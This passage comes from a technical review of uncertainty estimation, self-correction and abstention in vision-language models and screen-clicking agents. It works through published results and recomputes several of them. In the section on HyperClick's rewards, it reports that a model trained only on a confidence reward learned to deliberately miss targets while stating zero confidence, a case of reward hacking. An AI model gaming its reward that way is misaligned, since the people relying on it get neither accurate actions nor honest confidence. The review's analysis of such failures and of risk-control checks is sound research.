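Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed 16 VLMs an image similar to the original but with a different answer, and had each model write out its reasoning. They then gave each model the original image along with that misleading reasoning, which still influenced its answers. Deleting the sentences that described visual evidence weakened this influence far more than deleting the final answer did.

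Fan and colleagues got no reliable improvement from asking models to look again. Preventing the new computation from attending to the old reasoning worked better, cutting the share of old answers in five Qwen models from 39% to 4% and raising the share of right ones from 35% to 54%. The remaining 43% were neither, so removing misleading text does not guarantee a correct reading.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, used another method to make planted errors resemble natural ones. From several false details about a video, they chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Five models explicitly corrected fewer than 10% of these errors, and most of the correct answers were reached without addressing the false detail. The sample was only 100 questions.

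Other text-only experiments suggest that natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models received wrong messages from other models. When a DeepSeek model reasoned step by step, planted errors overrode its correct answers 9% of the time, down from 45% without such reasoning. For errors that models had actually made, reasoning did not help three of four models, and GPT-5.4 got worse.

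The same difference between planted and natural errors could limit the fine-tuning remedy. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small text-only models to recognize planted errors in arithmetic and Sudoku. One model recognized 94% of planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of natural ones. Another recognized 83% of planted multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones, even though the planted errors included nearly all the kinds that occurred naturally. Lyu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on planted falsehoods, so the gain on natural errors could be much smaller.

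The 50% recovery rate on scenes is probably too high for cases where the model has misread the image itself. The planted-sentence benchmark counts only questions that the model can answer unaided, so a second look at the image would usually show that the planted sentence is false. A second look is less likely to help when the model misread the image in the first place, as the critics in VISCO often did.

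The benchmark measures what happens after a false statement has entered the reasoning, but the effect on ordinary use also depends on how often that happens. A model that sees a black cap clearly will rarely write that it is red. If it made this kind of error on 1% of questions and corrected half of them, the rest would lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

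## Using confidence to decide when to check again or decline

When a model reviews its answers, it can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then reviews every answer. It corrects 10 of the 30 wrong answers but changes 12 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 68%, even though it corrected a third of its wrong answers and changed only about a sixth of its right ones.

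Let $a$ be the accuracy before the review, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The review then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = r(1-a) - s\,a$$

The review raises accuracy only if $a$ is below $r/(r+s)$, which is 0.66 in the example. The same review would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 58%. A more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose, so it needs a more reliable review.

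Confidence can help by limiting the review to doubtful answers. Suppose the 40 answers with the lowest confidence include 24 of the 30 wrong ones. At the same rates, reviewing only those 40 would repair 8 wrong answers and spoil about 3 right ones, raising accuracy to 75%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 40 would include only about 12 wrong answers, and the review would repair 4 and spoil about 5. The system could also decline the 40 doubtful questions. When confidence is informative, as in the first case, 54 of the other 60 answers are right, for a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 10%.

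The real gain from selective review could be smaller, because a model may be more likely to change a correct answer when it was unsure of it.

### Asking a model to revise

VLMs from 2024 usually did worse when asked to revise their answers. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with four prompts. One prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, and the other three told it to look again at the details, the context or the whole scene. Accuracy rose in only two of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, by 0.6 and 3.0 percentage points.

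MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5's score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 61.7% to 48.5% after one revision and to 39.2% after a second. On ScienceQA, two of the models lost more correct answers through revision than they gained. The prompt's wording probably made this worse, since asking a model what it missed implies that it missed something.

He and colleagues then used the revisions as training data, a method they call self-correction learning. Whenever a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, they paired the two responses. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. They wanted to improve the model's first answer, so the trained model doesn't review its answers in use.

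The four trained models improved by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points across eight benchmarks. For LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniCPM, ordinary fine-tuning on only the right responses produced more than half of that gain. The method needs an answer key to decide which response to prefer, so the model is not learning purely from its own judgment.

### Training on noise, then voting

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, first trained a model to have more useful confidence scores and then used those scores to combine several attempts at a question. Their model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Its confidence is a kind of token-probability score that uses the $k$ most probable tokens at each step:

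$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest probability at step $t$. The score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the others are then very negative. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001 give 4.6, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. (The paper's text states the opposite, that a lower value means more certainty, but its examples and its reward treat a higher value as more confident.)

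The training set has 1,936 questions. Each image comes with a copy that has noise over the parts most relevant to the question. The model answers from both versions, and the reward for confidence is

$$R_\text{conf} = \alpha\tanh(\beta\,\Delta C) + (2Y-1)\,C_\text{norm}$$

where $\Delta C$ is the confidence with the original image minus the confidence with the noisy one, $Y$ is again the outcome (1 or 0), and $C_\text{norm}$ is the confidence after normalization. The first term rewards the model for losing confidence when the evidence disappears. The second rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones. There are separate rewards for accuracy and format.

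Unlike the Brier score, the second term does not reward calibrated confidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected value is $(2p-1)\,C_\text{norm}$. The best policy is therefore maximum confidence when $p$ is above 0.5 and minimum confidence when it is below, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right should get the same confidence score as one that is certain to be right.

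Measured calibration was still very poor after training. On MathVision, ECE fell from 0.646 to 0.622, but accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, which is enough to explain the whole fall. AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594. Confidence did become more responsive to image damage. Across four kinds of damage, it changed by between −0.32 and +0.11 before training and fell by 0.86 to 1.39 after training, on a scale where typical values are around 15 to 17.

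When the trained model is in use, three procedures contribute to a shared vote:

- **Voting.** The model answers eight times, and each answer counts in proportion to its confidence. An outside "expert" model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then adds its own stated confidence in each candidate answer.
- **Reflection.** The expert writes a critique, and the smaller model answers again.
- **Visual check.** The model answers once more, using token probabilities that favor whatever the original image supports more strongly than a noisy copy does.

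The method Du and colleagues specify runs all three procedures exactly once for every question, although they describe it as routing an answer to the appropriate procedure according to its confidence. The expert chooses the order, which makes no difference because each procedure only adds to the vote. Confidence therefore affects how much an answer counts but doesn't determine whether the model checks it again.

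In one example, the question is how many bricks are missing from a wall. After the first vote, the wrong answer, 4, led the right one, 6, by 0.65 to 0.55. The reflection and the visual check both produced 6, which reversed the result.

| Method | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.7% | 23.0% | 60.2% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.8% | 30.1% | 69.0% | 57.5% |
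| Training and all three procedures | 79.5% | 42.4% | 71.3% | 66.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the procedures. On MathVision, training alone raised accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4%, while the published figure for the procedures alone is 38.0%. The true figure is probably about 40.5%, because 38.0% is also the procedures' score on the open-ended questions, and 40.5% is midway between that and their 43.0% on the multiple-choice ones. Training would then add only about 2 points to the full system.

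Much of the remaining improvement comes from the expert model. On a smaller version of MathVision, majority voting scored 27.7%. The full method scored 32.6% when the 7-billion-parameter model served as its own expert, 41.5% with GPT-5 as the expert and 43.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a stronger model, the improvement was therefore less than a third of that with Gemini, and some of this smaller gain may come from the training.

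This is good evidence that help from a strong model improves a weak one, but fairly weak evidence that self-criticism helps. It may also be simpler to give the question to the strong model. In the tests by Xuan and colleagues, o3 got 56.0% on MathVision on its own.

### Training a model to check itself

In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to check its work within a single long response. GPT-4o, given the correct answers, wrote example traces that alternate between solving, checking and correcting. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of these, then had it write its own. A stronger "teacher" VLM ranked the model's traces, and the researchers used the rankings for DPO, collecting new traces as the model changed.

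| Stage | Average accuracy | Errors noticed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.9% | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 59.8% | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| After DPO | 62.5% | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% |

If the last two columns are shares of the wrong and the right answers respectively, the calculation from the start of this section can be repeated here. For a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, checking would add about 2 right answers before training, 1 after fine-tuning and 5 after DPO. Fine-tuning on examples of correction made the model change more answers, including right ones. DPO, which then trained it on comparisons of good and bad traces, reduced that damage.

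It is unclear how much of the 4.6-point gain in accuracy comes from checking, because the model also received thousands of additional training examples, many with reasoning by GPT-4o. Checking also makes responses longer. In a question about a food web, the trained model wrote "Wait, let me recheck my solution" four times, and only one check found an error, a misread arrow. Qian and colleagues measure accuracy when the model answers every question, so they report no result at a fixed risk.

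A more selective method is to reconsider an answer only if it fails a check. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each of its answers with five yes-or-no prompts. These cover whether the answer is right, whether visible evidence supports it, whether the evidence it requires is present, whether it fits the whole scene, and whether it contains a mistake. The score is the average probability of "yes", much like P(True) with five wordings. The model keeps an answer that scores at least 0.5 and otherwise tries again, producing at most three answers.

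For example, a model asked to find a percentage in a table first answered 1.39%, which came from the wrong section and scored 0.27. Its second answer, 2.52%, came from the wrong year and scored 0.44. Its third, 3.14%, was right and scored 0.82.

The researchers trained the model to answer correctly and to give high scores only to correct answers. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. A decision counts as correct if the model keeps a correct answer or reconsiders a wrong one.

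| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, untrained self-check | Accuracy, trained with five checks | Right decisions, untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 55.1% | 57.5% | 63.1% | 68.9% / 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 60.5% | 63.6% | 68.6% | 72.3% / 79.7% |
| InternVL3 2B | 56.5% | 59.4% | 65.2% | 70.1% / 78.5% |

Even the untrained check improved accuracy, unlike the requests to revise in the 2024 study. One likely reason is that a "yes" leaves the answer unchanged. Accuracy still depended on the prompt's wording. Across the five prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model scored between 47.2% and 52.4% on VQA, a set of general image questions.

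It is hard to tell how much the trained check contributes to the improvement. Zhu and colleagues report results for training on answers alone, but these match the untrained model's results to two decimal places on every benchmark. Training almost never leaves every score unchanged, so the numbers are probably a copy of the baseline. Ordinary training on answers could account for a large part of the improvement.

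The compute figures are also doubtful. The trained 7-billion-parameter model took an average of 2.09 turns on ScienceQA. Since the maximum is three, it must have reconsidered at least 54% of its first answers, even though it got about 85% right before training and the paper reports that 90% of its decisions were right. The paper may count turns differently from how it describes them. Each answer also needs five checks instead of one, though each check produces only a short yes-or-no reply. After three attempts the system returns the last answer whatever its score, so it never abstains, and the paper doesn't report coverage or risk.

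Self-checks should also have to outperform token probabilities, which require no extra computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two in text-only models. A true-or-false self-check raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886 on difficult science questions. It lowered the AUROC of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.614 to 0.494 on questions about common misconceptions.

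### A separate model that inspects the evidence

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) leaves the answer unchanged and uses a second model to decide whether to accept it. The answering model has to zoom in on the image and return the cropped regions that support its answer. The second model, a "selector" with 4 billion parameters, then reads the question, image, reasoning, crops and answer. It scores whether the answer is right, whether the crops contain the relevant region, and whether they support the answer. The confidence is a weighted sum of the three scores.

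The labels for the second score come from outlines of the relevant objects. A set of crops counts as good if it covers at least 75% of the outlined area on average. Another VLM supplies the labels for the third score, and people agreed with it in 92% of 200 cases.

The researchers trained the selector only on answers from an open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and then applied it to o3 and Gemini 3 Pro on five benchmarks it had not been trained on. The table compares its coverage with that of an otherwise identical selector trained only to predict whether the answer is right. Both selectors received the crops as input.

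| Benchmark | Highest risk allowed | o3: accuracy | o3: coverage, ordinary / SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro: accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro: coverage, ordinary / SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details) | 5% | 85.9% | 0% / 23.1% | 94.3% | 40.7% / 95.0% |
| HR-Bench (large images) | 1% | 82.0% | 1.0% / 8.0% | 90.1% | 4.5% / 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (mixed tasks) | 5% | 58.7% | 0.1% / 1.7% | 63.2% | 1.2% / 12.2% |
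| VizWiz (photos by blind users) | 20% | 46.9% | 0% / 11.7% | 43.6% | 0% / 8.1% |
| AdVQA (adversarial questions) | 10% | 72.4% | 3.8% / 8.2% | 81.4% | 32.5% / 33.3% |

SIEVES did better in all ten comparisons, but coverage was mostly low. On the photographs by blind users, a system that tolerated one error in five could answer only about a tenth of the questions. The one very high figure, 95.0%, is less impressive because Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was already only 5.7%, and an untrained selector that used the probability of "yes" reached 93.5%. The differences are also large at these risk limits. Averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%, SIEVES raised coverage for o3 by between 0.9 and 9.8 percentage points.

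The figures in the table depend on someone being able to choose the right threshold for each benchmark. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested a threshold chosen in advance on other data, with o3 as the answering model. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and an abstention scored 0. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary selector.

Based on o3's accuracies, answering every question would have scored about 7.5, more than the ordinary selector did. The fixed threshold made SIEVES far too cautious on the easy questions in HR-Bench, where it scored 17.9 and answering everything would have scored 46. The threshold was very useful on the hard questions in VizWiz, where SIEVES scored 6.3 and answering everything would have scored −59.

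Generating the answers cost an average of $1.85 per 100 questions, and the selector added less than one cent, compared with $9.83 for checking agreement among five answers. At 5% risk, agreement covered 59.4% of questions on V* Bench and the selector covered 42.6%, but agreement did worse than the selector on MME-RealWorld-Lite and VizWiz. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all four benchmarks in that comparison.

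The score for locating the relevant region seems to account for most of the improvement in coverage. With Pixel-Reasoner's answers, adding this score raised average coverage from 24.1% to 27.0%, and adding the third score left it at 27.0%. A crop can't show that the model knows a fact, so the method best suits questions where the main difficulty is finding the right detail.

### Declining unanswerable questions

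Training a model to decline, like training it to revise, can make it lose right answers. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted these losses for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The test has 5,626 ordinary multiple-choice questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones, where the right option is missing or where the options or the image don't fit the question. Every question includes "none of the above", and choosing it counts as abstaining.

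Zhang compared ReFrain, a method that leaves the VLM unchanged, with two ways of training the VLM. ReFrain uses a linear classifier that estimates whether a question is answerable, based on the VLM's scores for the first token of its answer. The classifier needs no extra pass through the VLM. If the estimate is below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang set the threshold on separate data by limiting how many right answers ReFrain could discard.

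| Method | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.2% | 54.6% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on abstention | 85.3% | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Fine-tuning with an image–text matching signal | 86.9% | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 87.2% | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 87.1% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
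| Same classifier, usual threshold of 0.5 | 81.9% | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

The third row shows that a small change in accuracy can hide larger changes in individual answers. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but the model corrected 41 wrong answers and made 62 new errors on questions it had previously answered correctly, which someone who relied on the earlier model would notice.

Fine-tuning on abstention detected more unanswerable questions than either strict version of ReFrain, but how many right answers it lost depended on the test. On a separate set of science diagrams, it lost 4 of 836 right answers, corrected 5 wrong ones and abstained correctly on 71.0% of the unanswerable questions. ReFrain with the 0.5% limit lost no right answers and abstained correctly on 66.1%.

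The limit on losses is a target and not a guarantee. When Zhang allowed 1%, the actual loss on the main test was 1.24%. (The section on clicking on screens covers thresholds with statistical guarantees.)

A classifier that detected wrong answers well was less effective at detecting unanswerable questions than one trained to recognize them. Zhang replaced the original classifier with one trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct, which it did with an AUROC of 0.904. With the same 0.5% limit, the model correctly abstained on only 58.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 74.1% using the original classifier. Using the probability of the model's most likely answer instead gave little improvement, at 59.3%.

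## Clicking on screens

A VLM that operates a computer has to find the right place on the screen for each click or tap, a task called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the export menu" and writes the coordinates of a point. The click counts as correct if the point lies inside the box that marks the target.

Most tasks take many clicks, so small error rates add up. If each click is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting ten clicks in a row right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An agent can recover from many wrong clicks because it sees the next screenshot and can go back, but it can't take back a payment or a sent message.

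A confidence score could stop some wrong clicks before they happen. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong clicks and 10% of the right ones, and a person handles the flagged clicks. Unnoticed errors fall from 5% to 1% per click, so about 90% of ten-click tasks contain none. But the system interrupts about three-quarters of tasks at least once, so false alarms matter almost as much as missed errors.

### A confidence with every click

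*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HyperClick, a VLM from Xiaomi trained to output a confidence with each click. HyperClick is built from Qwen2.5-VL and has versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It outputs only a point and a confidence to three decimal places, such as (412, 88) and 0.873, with no written reasoning.

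Training uses GRPO, with eight replies to each instruction. Each reply earns the sum of three rewards:

$$R = F + Y + \bigl[1 - (c - C)^2\bigr]$$

$F$ is 1 if the reply has the right format, and $Y$ is 1 if the click hits the target. The last term compares the stated confidence $c$ with a target value $C$. For a click outside the box, $C$ is 0. For a click inside the box, it follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

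$$C = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the center of the box. The spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are a quarter of the box's width and height, so a small button has a narrower peak than a large one.

Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of the rewards on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 clicks in everyday phone, web and desktop software.

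| Rewards used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL 7B) | 88.8% |
| Format | 89.3% |
| Correctness | 92.3% |
| Confidence | 2.1% |
| Format and correctness | 92.3% |
| Correctness and confidence | 91.0% |
| All three | 93.7% |

The model trained with only the confidence reward learned to miss the target and state a confidence of 0, exploiting the same loophole as Damani and colleagues' text-only model.

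Zhang and colleagues have weak evidence for their further claim that the confidence reward improved accuracy. Adding it to the other two rewards raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about 18 clicks, but adding it to the correctness reward alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Closeness to the center or chance of success?

The target confidence is 1 for a click at the exact center of a button, 0.61 halfway from the center to the middle of an edge, 0.14 at the middle of an edge, and 0.02 at a corner. All of these clicks press the button, so the target for a correct click measures how central it is, which makes no difference to the user.

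Training on this confidence target can make a model underconfident. As an extreme case, suppose a model always clicks inside the correct box, spreads its clicks evenly over it and states exactly the confidence it was trained to state. Its average confidence would be 0.36 and its accuracy 100%, for an ECE of 0.64. Real models aim near the center of the box, so the distortion should be much smaller, but it is always toward underconfidence because the confidence target is never higher than the outcome.

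The model isn't shown the box, so its best policy is to state the expected target, which is the chance of a hit multiplied by the average closeness of the hits. A click with a 90% chance of hitting and an average closeness of 0.7 when it hits should get 0.63. Zhang and colleagues intend the target for ranking clicks and deciding when to abstain, and they acknowledge that it is not meant as an absolute probability.

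Even so, their main evidence is the ECE, which does treat the number as a probability. They measured it on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder set of 1,581 clicks on tiny targets in professional software, shown on large screens. Two versions of UI-TARS, a family of models specialized for screens, had ECEs of 0.589 and 0.481, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B had 0.631. HyperClick-7B had an ECE of 0.249 and was accurate on 48.2% of the clicks.

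Better accuracy explains part of the improvement in ECE. Qwen2.5-VL got 26.8% right, and since it was overconfident, its average confidence was about 0.90. With the same confidence but HyperClick's accuracy, its ECE would have been about 0.42. The remaining drop, from 0.42 to 0.249, must come from HyperClick's confidence scores, which averaged at most 0.73.

Calibration does improve, but this doesn't show whether the confidence score can be used to tell wrong clicks from correct ones. Zhang and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor the risk at any coverage, the two results that would best support their claim about ranking and abstention.

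They also tried a simpler target, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The reward is then the same as in RLCR, apart from the format term and a constant, so it favors stating the true chance of success. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 92.7%, one point below the Gaussian version. Unfortunately, they give no ECE for this variant. A user would probably accept one point less accuracy for a confidence score that matches the true chance of success.

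### A number without reasons

Zhang and colleagues call their method self-critiqued reinforcement learning, but "stated confidence with a training reward" would be a more accurate description, because HyperClick outputs only a number. A critique, in the sense of a judgment with reasons, would include an explanation, such as that the screen has two Save buttons or that a menu covers the target.

The confidence score does seem to involve some checking of the click. The researchers replaced the model's coordinates with other points on the same screen and had it generate a confidence score for each. Confidence was high around the correct element and low elsewhere, whereas a model that judged only the difficulty of the instruction would have given every point the same score. However, the published examples are a few heat maps, and they don't settle the more important case, where the model picks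 the wrong button and its confidence may peak there instead.

The score is also somewhat noisy. When the 7-billion-parameter model rated the same click repeatedly, the variance averaged 0.019, or a standard deviation of about 0.14. A click that scores 0.6 on one run could easily fall below a threshold of 0.5 on the next, though Zhang and colleagues describe the score as stable.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones that comes closer to a critique. One trained model scores the risk of each proposed action. If the risk is too high, a second model writes an explanation, for example that the user asked to chat but the agent is about to press "Transfer". It then recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. Both models are separate from the agent, so the agent isn't criticizing its own work.

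### Ten clicks instead of one

Consistency confidence needs some adaptation for clicks, because two different points can lie on the same button. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, sampled ten clicks for each instruction and measured how they spread over the screen. Their program divides the screenshot into small squares, counts the clicks in each and joins neighboring busy squares into regions. The uncertainty score combines three quantities:

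- how close the second-best region comes to the best one
- the entropy of the regions' shares
- one minus the sum of the squared shares

If all ten clicks land in one square, the score is close to 0. If six land on one "Exit" button and four on another, it is about 0.62.

The method discards any square with less than 30% as many clicks as the busiest one. If eight clicks land on one button and two on another, the method ignores the second button and the score is again close to 0. But the model's answer is chosen at random from the ten clicks, so there is still a 20% chance that it falls on the discarded button.

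On ScreenSpot-Pro, the score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82 for six models. For the four models with usable token probabilities, its AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of the average token probability, and it took ten times the computation.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The more original part of SafeGround is the way it sets the threshold. The user chooses a maximum risk $\alpha$. The program then tries thresholds on held-out clicks with known answers. For each threshold, it counts the accepted clicks $n$ and the wrong ones among them $X$, and computes a cautious upper limit on the true error rate:

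$$R_{\max} = \sup\{R : \Pr(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le X) \ge 0.05\}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest error rate at which $X$ or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. The program picks the loosest threshold for which $R_{\max}$ is no higher than $\alpha$. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the requested risk is unattainable.

Such limits need a lot of data. With 50 accepted clicks and no errors, $R_{\max}$ is still 5.8%. A 1% limit requires at least 299 accepted clicks with no errors. Wang and colleagues set their thresholds on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 clicks, with models that got 41% to 52% right, so they could not have guaranteed a 1% risk. The lowest risk in their table of combined results is 34%, and one model, GTA1-7B, could not meet even 42%. If a third of the accepted clicks may be wrong, the guarantee is of little use for approving payments.

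It also depends on held-out and future clicks being exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of apps, screens and instructions in no special order. A redesigned app can break this assumption. The limit applies to the average over all accepted clicks, so the error rate on payment screens could be far higher than on search boxes.

The proof also has a gap, because it covers a single threshold fixed in advance, while the program scans every possible threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes. With so many thresholds tested, one may pass by luck. The usual remedy is to test thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, but SafeGround's program continues after failures.

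Each model's error rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the benchmark, stayed below the chosen risk limit. This is only partly reassuring, because random splits make the clicks exchangeable by design and the average doesn't show whether the limit holds in 95% of cases.

Feng and colleagues use a related method, conformal risk control, to limit harmful actions on phones. They choose the loosest threshold at which

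$$\frac{\text{harmful actions executed} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of proposed actions in the held-out data. They explain that $\alpha = 0.01$ means no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, executes only 200 and causes harm with 10 of them, the rate is 1% by this formula and 5% of what it executed. And where fewer than 1% of proposed actions are harmful to begin with, the limit may allow the system to execute all of them.

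They report that their system met its target on benchmarks including Phone-Harm, their own set of 150 harmful and 150 ordinary tasks. They note that actions within a task are correlated, and they split the data by blocks of actions to reduce this problem. Even if a 1% limit per action holds, up to 20% of tasks could include a harmful action when each task has 20 proposed actions.

### Sending doubtful clicks to a stronger model

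Instead of sending doubtful clicks to a person, Wang and colleagues sent them to Gemini 3 Pro, which got 53.3% right when it handled every click. The table shows the best result for each smaller model across five risk levels.

| Smaller model | Alone | With Gemini for doubtful clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 55.2% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 55.2% |
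| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 54.7% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 53.1% |

Every smaller model improved, but mostly just to about Gemini's level. Only combining Gemini with Holo1.5-7B clearly beat Gemini alone, by 5.4 percentage points. The two models must have failed on different clicks, and the uncertainty score was good enough to make use of that difference. For the other models, the benefit is mainly fewer calls to an expensive model.

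The guarantee limits errors only among the clicks that the smaller model executes. Gemini's clicks go through without any threshold, so the combined system's error rate can exceed the chosen risk level. With Holo1.5-7B at a risk level of 34%, the combined system was wrong 41% of the time.

### Which digit is uncertain?

Most models write a coordinate digit by digit, and the digits are not equally important. If the model wavers between 502 and 508, the click probably stays on the same button. If it wavers between 502 and 602, it may hit a different one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, used this to build a score called place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE):

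$$c = -\frac{\sum_k v_k H_k}{\sum_k v_k}$$

$H_k$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for digit $k$, and $v_k$ is 100, 10 or 1, depending on the digit's place, so the hundreds digit gets about 90% of the weight. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more confidence. The score uses probabilities that the model computes anyway, so it needs no samples and no training.

In one example, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 for the hundreds digit and 2.29 for the units digit, while a wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. By a plain average over the digits, the correct click was less certain than the wrong one, but PACE ranked it as more certain. P(True) was 0.98 for both clicks.

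The table shows AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro for three open models.

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| P(True) | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| SafeGround, ten samples | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Entropy, whole reply | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Entropy, coordinates only | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

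Stated confidence was worse than chance for all three models. PACE was the best signal, though weighting digits by place value accounts for only part of its lead. Plain entropy over the coordinates did well, and the weighting added 0.022 on average. On ScreenSpot-v2, the weighting added more, an average of 0.066 over eight models. Using the hundreds digit alone was almost as good as PACE overall, but when the click and the target shared their hundreds digits, the tens digit was usually the most informative.

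SafeGround did worse than ordinary token probabilities in Li and colleagues' tests, the reverse of the result in its own paper. The two studies used different models and tested different clicks. Li and colleagues judged the click the model makes without random sampling, while Wang and colleagues judged one of the ten samples. A stray sample is likely to be wrong and also increases the spread, which probably made errors easier to detect in SafeGround's own tests.

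The abstention results need some caution. When EvoCUA-8B executed only the half of its clicks with the highest confidence, 81.0% of them were right. Those correct clicks alone would be 40.5% of all clicks, yet the paper elsewhere gives an overall accuracy of 35.2%. The published figures are consistent if the model got about 55% right in the ranking tests, so those tests probably left out many of the failures, perhaps because some replies did not contain the two three-digit coordinates that PACE needs. PACE also needs access to token probabilities, and its score ranks clicks but can't be read directly as a probability.

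### No single best signal

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compared 27 methods, not including PACE, on four open models and four sets of clicks. Small classifiers trained on the models' activations were the most dependable, and the best activation-based method had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89 for every combination of model and click set. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60 for general models and 0.54 for models specialized in screens, so training a model to click does not seem to improve its ability to rate its clicks.

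Outsiders can't see the activations of commercial models, which leaves fewer options. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for three of them.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.556 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.524 | 0.695 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.966 | 0.817 | 0.880 | 0.636 |

Gemini's 0.966 is remarkably high, and a little suspicious. Its confidence was near its maximum for 125 clicks, of which 95% were right, and near zero for another 148, of which 2% were right. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a genuine signal. But Gemini got only 45% right on this easy set, where Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 88%. On ScreenSpot-Pro it got 31%, while the earlier Gemini 3 Pro got 53% in SafeGround's tests. The prompt may have caused problems with Gemini's coordinates, in which case its confidence would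 have been detecting unusable replies more than misread screens.

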